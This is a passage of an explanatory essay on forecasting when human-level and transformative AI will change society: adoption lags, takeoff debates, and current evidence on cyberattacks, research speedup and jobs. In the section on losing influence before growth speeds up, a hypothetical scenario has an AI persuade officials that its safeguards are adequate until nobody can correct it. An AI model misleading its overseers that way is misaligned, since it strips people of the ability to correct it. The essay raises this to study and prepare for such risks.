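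Bottlenecks also explain why AI that can do most tasks may still be unable to do most jobs. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge AI's answers on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. They project that by 2030, leading models will complete most such tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time. If a job required 20 of these tasks in a row, failures were independent, and no one corrected mistakes, AI would complete all 20 only 8% to 54% of the time.

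### Why the lag could last decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, and they think adoption can move only as fast as people and institutions change. Factory owners, for example, took about forty years to get large gains from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

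On this view, human-level AI may still be an upper bound, but the bound is too late to be of much use to a forecaster. For example, if human-level AI arrives in 2042 and large social change follows within forty years, the bound is 2082.

Recent forecasts support this. LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, according to Portfolio. That is far below the share of text-based tasks that Mertens and colleagues expect AI to be able to do by then, although working hours also include physical work.

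Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between AI's abilities and its economic effect when they surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year. Substantial advances need not amount to human-level AI, so the forecasts don't show how these groups expect human-level AI to affect the economy.

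AI research itself may have bottlenecks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study that asked forecasters whether AI could compress six years of recent AI progress into two. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Forecasters put the chance at only 18% even in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Researchers often work towards unclear goals, and it can take them a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improves a model.

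### Why it could last only a few years

A company that bought electric motors still had to hire and train the people who installed them. Human-level AI could do much of the work of installing itself, including writing the software that connects it to an employer's records and training the remaining staff. The developer could also copy an AI that had learned a job, and a large hardware overhang would allow many copies to run from the start.

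In Alexander's fastest case, AI soon becomes much better than people at organising its own spread. In his slowest case, AI isn't clever enough to overcome the regulation that hinders its spread. He gives a 25% chance that the diffusion gap will be less than three years and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten. His main evidence is that AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer did by nearly every measure. For instance, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' revenue did at the same stage.

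AI companies have adopted AI especially quickly. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months. Researchers at Anthropic estimated that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, though this is probably an overestimate. These companies build the tools, employ people who understand them and don't have to wait for a supplier, so hospitals and courts will probably take longer to adopt AI.

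Other companies' use of OpenAI's models, measured in tokens, has also grown quickly. But tokens are a poor measure of adoption, because a company that lets an AI agent work for longer uses more tokens even if it doesn't automate any more jobs.

The history of earlier technologies is good evidence about delays from physical construction, testing and law, but weaker evidence about delays from a shortage of skilled people, since human-level AI would supply those skills. The lag would therefore probably be short for research and programming and longer for construction and medicine.

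### Putting lag estimates into the bound

Alexander's numbers give a surprisingly weak bound. He gives AGI a 50% chance by 2034 and the diffusion gap a 50% chance of lasting ten years or more, so the minimum chance that AI will do half of knowledge work jobs by 2044 is

50% − 50% = 0

For 2055, the minimum is 75% − 50%, or 25%. If the gap is independent of when AGI arrives, the minimums rise to 25% for 2044 and about 38% for 2055.

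AI Impacts' survey contains another estimate of the lag. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how likely a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress would be within two years of HLMI, and within 30. The median answers were 20% and 80%. With 30 years allowed for the lag, the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 gives

P(much faster progress by 2077) ≥ 50% − 20% = 30%

An allowance of two years gives a negative number, which is uninformative. The median respondents were fairly confident that HLMI would eventually have this effect, but not that it would happen quickly, so the survey supports only a distant deadline.

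### When the bound fails

The date form of the bound fails if nobody ever builds human-level AI, because there is then no date to add the lag to. The probability form still works if the forecaster counts the futures without human-level AI. LEAP's 80% chance by 2100 leaves 20% for futures in which it comes later or never. AI Impacts' survey dates assume that science continues without major disruption, so a forecaster has to lower the probabilities to allow for one. If there is a 10% chance of a disruption that prevents human-level AI, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 becomes 45%.

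Muehlhauser listed several such disruptions in his 2016 review, including the collapse of society and a decision to stop developing AI because of safety concerns. Whether to stop has become a political question. In September 2026, the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and President Trump rejected the idea. In a poll that month, 48% of Americans favoured pausing AI development, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

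A ban on superintelligence might still allow human-level AI, depending on its terms, and a temporary pause would only postpone the deadline. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, but does not forecast, a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under this plan, a change that needed superintelligence would have to wait an extra ten years, plus the lag.

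The bound can also fail after somebody has built human-level AI. A developer might keep the system private, a government might reserve it for its army, or the law might forbid employers to use it. The lag is then unlimited, so the forecaster has to include these cases in the chance that the lag is longer than L. If the first example included a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives but stays unused, on top of the 10% chance that adoption takes more than five years, the minimum probability of the change by 2045 would fall from 40% to 30%.

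The change could still happen. Weaker AI might be enough for it, and companies have not yet made full use of the AI they have. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that even if development of the most advanced AI stopped today, existing systems could support years of innovation and economic growth as companies built more data centres.

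## Large changes that can come before human-level AI

AI reaches human level only once it matches people at every skill, including the slowest to improve. A particular social change may depend on just a few skills, so AI can become good enough to cause it long before reaching human level.

Suppose machines match people at programming in 2027, at scientific research in 2032 and at household repairs in 2050. If human-level AI requires all three skills, it arrives in 2050. A change that needs only programming and research becomes possible in 2032. Even if it takes ten years to spread, it will be complete eight years before human-level AI exists. Adding another skill to the definition can delay human-level AI but not bring it forward, so a stricter definition can leave more time for earlier changes.

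In his work for Open Philanthropy, Davidson treats the time between hugely influential AI and human-level AI as the main point of disagreement about how fast AI will develop. His best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do a fifth of cognitive work, measured by economic value. Faster growth in effective compute shortens that gap, which would last about seven years at the 3.6-fold annual growth he once expected, but less than four at the measured rate of 10.7-fold.

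### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wanted a term that classified AI by its effects instead of its resemblance to people. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

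- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that causes such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of a human.
- It is itself the main cause of the transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

An AI could meet the wage condition while still being unable to do nearly half of the world's paid work, measured by wages. It could meet the science condition without being able to drive a car. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, partly because he saw many ways to reach it without copying most of what a human brain does.

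The two definitions can give different dates. The wage condition concerns what AI can do, whereas the original definition requires society to have changed.

People also use "transformative" for much smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) separate three levels in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. All three involve practically irreversible change, which no group could undo, however determined and well resourced. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

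| Level | Change in society | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change in one area, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important parts of life, usually with a widespread rise in productivity | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | Change extreme enough to alter the long-run course of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

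Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs at the highest of these levels. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how large a change it meant, because others use "transformative" for ordinary new technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that even the AI of their time could be narrowly transformative if governments used it widely for surveillance or built swarms of armed drones. They also thought radical change was plausible without fully human-level AI, for instance if many separate systems together replaced most current jobs.

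### Gradual growth before the most powerful AI

Christiano expects AI to have large economic effects well before it reaches its full power. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% today.

He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse AI would already change the economy and military power almost as much.

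Yudkowsky accepts something like the first step but rejects the second. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he points to chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make each AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky still thinks the example shows that a small change in design can produce a large jump in general ability. He also argues that regulation would keep weaker AI from affecting output much. For example, researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would hardly speed up its arrival.

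The study of work tasks by Mertens and colleagues supports Christiano's first step. According to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026), they found that AI's abilities rise smoothly instead of in sudden surges, so people can generally see advances coming. But the effects may still come suddenly. A bank may have no use for an AI agent that makes one serious mistake a day, yet replace a whole department once agents make only one a year.

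Christiano's prediction also depends on how fast AI's output grows. A comment that appears with *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can substitute perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the total is 2 when AI output reaches 1 and 4 a year later, which is the first doubling in a single year. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. With a little growth in human output, the economy would therefore have doubled over those four years, before the one-year doubling began, as Christiano predicted.

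If AI output grows fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces only a third as much as people. AI has added only about a third to total output in the previous four years, so the one-year doubling comes before any four-year doubling. This order holds if AI output grows faster than roughly threefold a year. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, and better software lets each chip do more work, so AI output could grow faster than that. The comment, apparently by Christiano, raises his probability that the one-year doubling comes first from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

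### Services without a general agent

Large changes might also come from many specialised systems instead of one that can do everything. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which separate AI services translate documents, design aircraft or test software. Some services develop new services, so together they come to cover nearly every task that people want done. Drexler expects this to happen before anyone builds a single general agent that improves itself, because such an agent would be harder to build and would add little to what the services could already do.

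AI research consists of many human tasks, so developers can automate it piece by piece. One service might search for better network designs while another runs the experiments and a person chooses the goals. Progress could speed up long before machines take over the whole process. Drexler therefore recommends watching the automation of AI research as an early sign of faster technological change.

How long before human-level AI these changes would come depends on how human-level AI is defined. If it must be a single system, AI services could transform the economy before it exists. But the survey milestone HLMI requires only that machines can do every task, so a complete set of services would meet it. Under that definition, only changes that don't need the complete set would come before human-level AI.

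Developers now train one large general model and use it for translation, programming and many other jobs, which does not closely match Drexler's picture. A single improvement can therefore affect many tasks at once. His argument that automation proceeds piece by piece still applies, because general models are much better at some tasks than at others.

### Losing influence before growth speeds up

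A society could lose control over its future while its economy still looked normal. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo defines the "point of no return" as the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks there is a good chance it will come years before economic growth speeds up.

He argues that faster growth probably requires AI to do many jobs more cheaply than people, but that a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to guide a political faction. In one of his scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is better than people at science and at predicting human behaviour, but worse at recognising and handling objects, so it would not be human-level by AI Impacts' definition. It persuades officials that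 its safeguards are adequate, and by the time it becomes cheap enough to affect the economy, nobody can correct the mistake.

Political and military change can also happen faster than investment. A company that wants to use a new kind of robot has to design it, test it and build factories, while Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not speed up much until around 1850.

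Kokotajlo does not regard these arguments as conclusive, and he accepts that the point of no return could come with faster growth or years after it. The colonial example is good evidence that power can shift before output does, but weaker evidence about AI, because the conquerors were people with armies, whereas an AI would first have to get people to act for it. His scenarios also assume that AI will become good at politics or strategy before it becomes cheap and reliable enough to run much of the economy.

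### Which definitions current AI meets

By late 2026, AI was far better than most people at some kinds of intellectual work. It had proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove, and it could often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. It could also work out how to win unfamiliar games, though this cost far more than having people do it.

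AI's physical skills were far behind. No robot could do the whole job of an electrician, who has to reach awkward places in old buildings and work safely with whatever is there. AI therefore did not meet the definitions of human-level AI that cover everything a person can do.

It is harder to judge whether AI meets definitions limited to intellectual work. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation, so failing in one disqualifies it. AI companies still rely on human researchers to choose and direct much of their work, which suggests that AI falls short in at least the occupation of researcher.

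DeepMind's scale of AGI sets a lower standard. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, a "competent" AGI on this scale performs better than at least half of skilled adults, and DeepMind's researchers thought a system at this level might bring rapid social change. Current models arguably meet this standard on a wide range of written tasks, but their mistakes on long projects make the comparison difficult.

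Karnofsky's wage condition seems out of reach for now. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School worked with Accenture to estimate that AI can automate or assist with 41% of all work tasks (Harvard Gazette, *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet*, 2026). The 41% includes tasks that AI can only help with, so the share it can do alone must be smaller. Tasks are not the same as wages, but the estimate makes it unlikely that AI could replace the work behind half of all pay.

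| Definition | Requirement | Met in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI at any cost | Approximately everything a person can do | No, mainly because of physical work |
| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | No |
| LEAP's AGI | Outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Probably not |
| DeepMind's competent AGI | Better than half of skilled adults at a wide range of tasks | Arguably, for written work |
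| Karnofsky's wage condition | The tasks behind more than half of world wages, at about human cost | Probably not |

Any large disruption AI causes now would be an example of change before human-level AI. The best candidates are cyberattacks, AI research and the labour market.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that attacks using autonomous AI tools had risen noticeably since September. Security staff normally use these tools to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but attackers use them to find computers exposed to the internet and try long lists of weak passwords. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes speed as the main change, since a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento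 de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), attackers combined the tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones, and they breached some systems and made some services unavailable.

The link to AI is fairly firm, because the NCSC identified the kind of tool behind the incidents. The size of the change is less clear, because UA.News mentions only "several" incidents and gives no total.

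Earlier counts of cyberattacks are a baseline for future ones. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* (2025) reports that the NCSC handled a record 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), the agency received 1,831 reports the following year, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Unless the agency changed how it classifies attacks, nationally significant ones fell by more than half just before the autumn rise.

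One reasonable threshold for a disruptive change would be a sustained rate above the 2025 record of 17 nationally significant attacks a month. The published figures do not show that Britain has crossed this threshold, but they cover only the period before September, so it may have crossed it since.

The change might still be narrowly transformative if it is irreversible. Anyone can download some of the attack tools for free, and no government can recall every copy. But the attacks have relied on old weaknesses, such as poor passwords, which organisations can fix. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames years of neglected security rather than new AI methods, but he also warns of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

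### Research inside AI companies

AI has already changed how the leading AI companies work. OpenAI's use of AI for internal programming, for example, has risen a hundredfold, but that increase is a poor measure of how much the company's research has sped up.

METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which comes closer to measuring AI's effect on the pace of improvement. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimated, it raised the pace by about 70%. If it caused less than half, as Tadepalli argues, it raised the pace by less than 45%. Both estimates are substantial, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

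Forecasters have considered the chance that AI will compress six years of progress into two, a threefold speedup. A 1.9-fold speedup falls short of that threshold, even if AI caused all of it, but Cotra thinks Anthropic has probably met her own threshold.

Few people work at these companies, so automating their jobs would barely affect national employment. The larger effect would come through the companies' products. If research keeps speeding up, every later change that depends on better AI will come sooner, including human-level AI.

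### Productivity

Productivity growth has risen sharply in a few American industries. Eric Basmajian of EPB Research looked at information, professional services and finance, which are generally considered the heaviest users of AI. Output per worker there has grown about 5% a year since the end of 2022, compared with 2.2% a year from 2005 to 2022. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose only from 0.9% to 1.4%, according to *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026).

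The three industries produce about a quarter of private output, so their extra 2.8 percentage points add about 0.7 points a year to productivity growth in the private economy. If AI caused all of it, that would be a large effect for one technology.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the rise in US productivity. In the information industry, output rose 35% between late 2022 and mid-2026 while employment fell 10%, so output per job rose 50%, compared with 35% if employment had stayed the same. Some companies may have been cutting staff they overhired during the pandemic. The rise in productivity also began in 2022, when interest rates were rising and today's AI agents did not exist. A *Financial Times* analysis found little comparable rise in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, although companies there can buy the same AI.

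Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat a widespread rise in productivity as a key sign that a technology is as transformative as electricity was. A gain concentrated in industries with about 15% of jobs does not meet that test. One would expect roughly this pattern early on if AI were going to meet the test later, but also if the gain were going to stay in a few industries.

### Employment

Most people would consider job losses as large as those of the "China shock" disruptive. Between 2000 and 2007, cheap Chinese imports eliminated an estimated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs, or about 54,000 to 71,000 every three months, and devastated many manufacturing towns.

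AI's effect appears to be well below this. The Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimated in October 2026 that employment in the American industries most exposed to AI was about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months. Hiring to build data centres and other AI projects roughly made up for the loss. American employers cited AI in 120,136 announced job cuts from January to September, about 21% of the total, but companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Announced cuts also leave out new hiring, so they don't measure net job losses.

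Young workers show the clearest sign of change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no widespread loss of jobs in payroll records covering millions of Americans up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work rather than helping someone do it.

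The gap remains after leaving out technology companies and allowing for higher interest rates. But it shrinks after allowing for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller effect than the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an early indicator and do not claim that AI caused it.

The mix of occupations has shifted slightly. Moder and Pommer found in *AI and the US labour market* that employment in American jobs at high risk of substitution by AI, such as graphic design, fell more than 4% between 2019 and 2025, while employment in low-risk jobs, such as electrical work, rose 13%. The high-risk share of all employment fell only from 35% to 33%. The period includes the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT's release.

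The Yale Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The American unemployment rate was about 4.1%. AI may well have made it harder for some young people to find a first job, but the United States has not had a disruption on the scale of the China shock.

### An ordinary technology so far

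These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. Companies are finding uses for it gradually, and the gains are largest where it is easiest to adopt. Fuller found that only about a third of companies' AI experiments succeed, partly because of faulty data and untrained staff. If adoption stays gradual, society will have time to adjust.

A common reply is that economic statistics lag behind technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point to the productivity paradox, which the economist Robert Solow described in 1987, when computers were spreading but productivity had not risen. Technologies with many uses often raise productivity only after people improve them and invent other things to use with them. Job losses may lag too. Briggs notes that companies have tended to automate during recessions, so if the economy is growing, the losses could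 appear only in the next downturn.

Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, thinks the labour market so far has "very little predictive power" for AI's effects in five to 15 years. He expects significant job losses over the next couple of decades, but thinks most of the workers affected will find other jobs. In one scenario he examined with two other economists, 3 million people, about 2% of the labour force, are out of work because of AI at any given time.

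The lag is a good reason not to be reassured by today's national averages. But it is not evidence that a large change is coming, since the averages would look the same if AI's effects stayed small. More direct measures, such as how much research AI does without help or how many entry-level workers companies hire, are more useful. These have changed more than total employment or output, which makes it harder to argue that AI has had no effect, but they do not yet distinguish a slow transformation from a fast one.

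### Preparing before the deadline

A forecast of human-level AI, with time added for adoption, gives a latest date for some changes, but preparation has to be timed to the earliest date at which a change is reasonably likely. If a harmful change could come in 2030 and a defence takes five years to build, work on the defence should have started in 2025. That start date is the same whether human-level AI arrives in 2042 or 2060.

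Cybersecurity is the clearest case. The NCSC expects that by 2028, criminals will probably have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. AI Impacts' latest survey gives a median date of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A power company that waited until 2042 to replace its old control systems could be exposed for 14 years. Replacing weak passwords and outdated systems is worthwhile even if the forecast is wrong, because criminals without AI exploit them too.

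Deciding how much to spend on preparing for changes with weaker evidence is harder. A government would waste money if it retrained millions of workers for job losses that never came. It could instead agree in advance to expand unemployment benefits and training when a chosen indicator, such as hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI, passes a set level. This works for changes that have some early signs and can be partly reversed.

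Economic growth may be a poor signal for when to act on Kokotajlo's point of no return. Smaller changes might not give warning either. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think radical change could arrive without a series of milder changes first. If so, a government that waited to act until AI had an effect comparable to electricity's would act too late.
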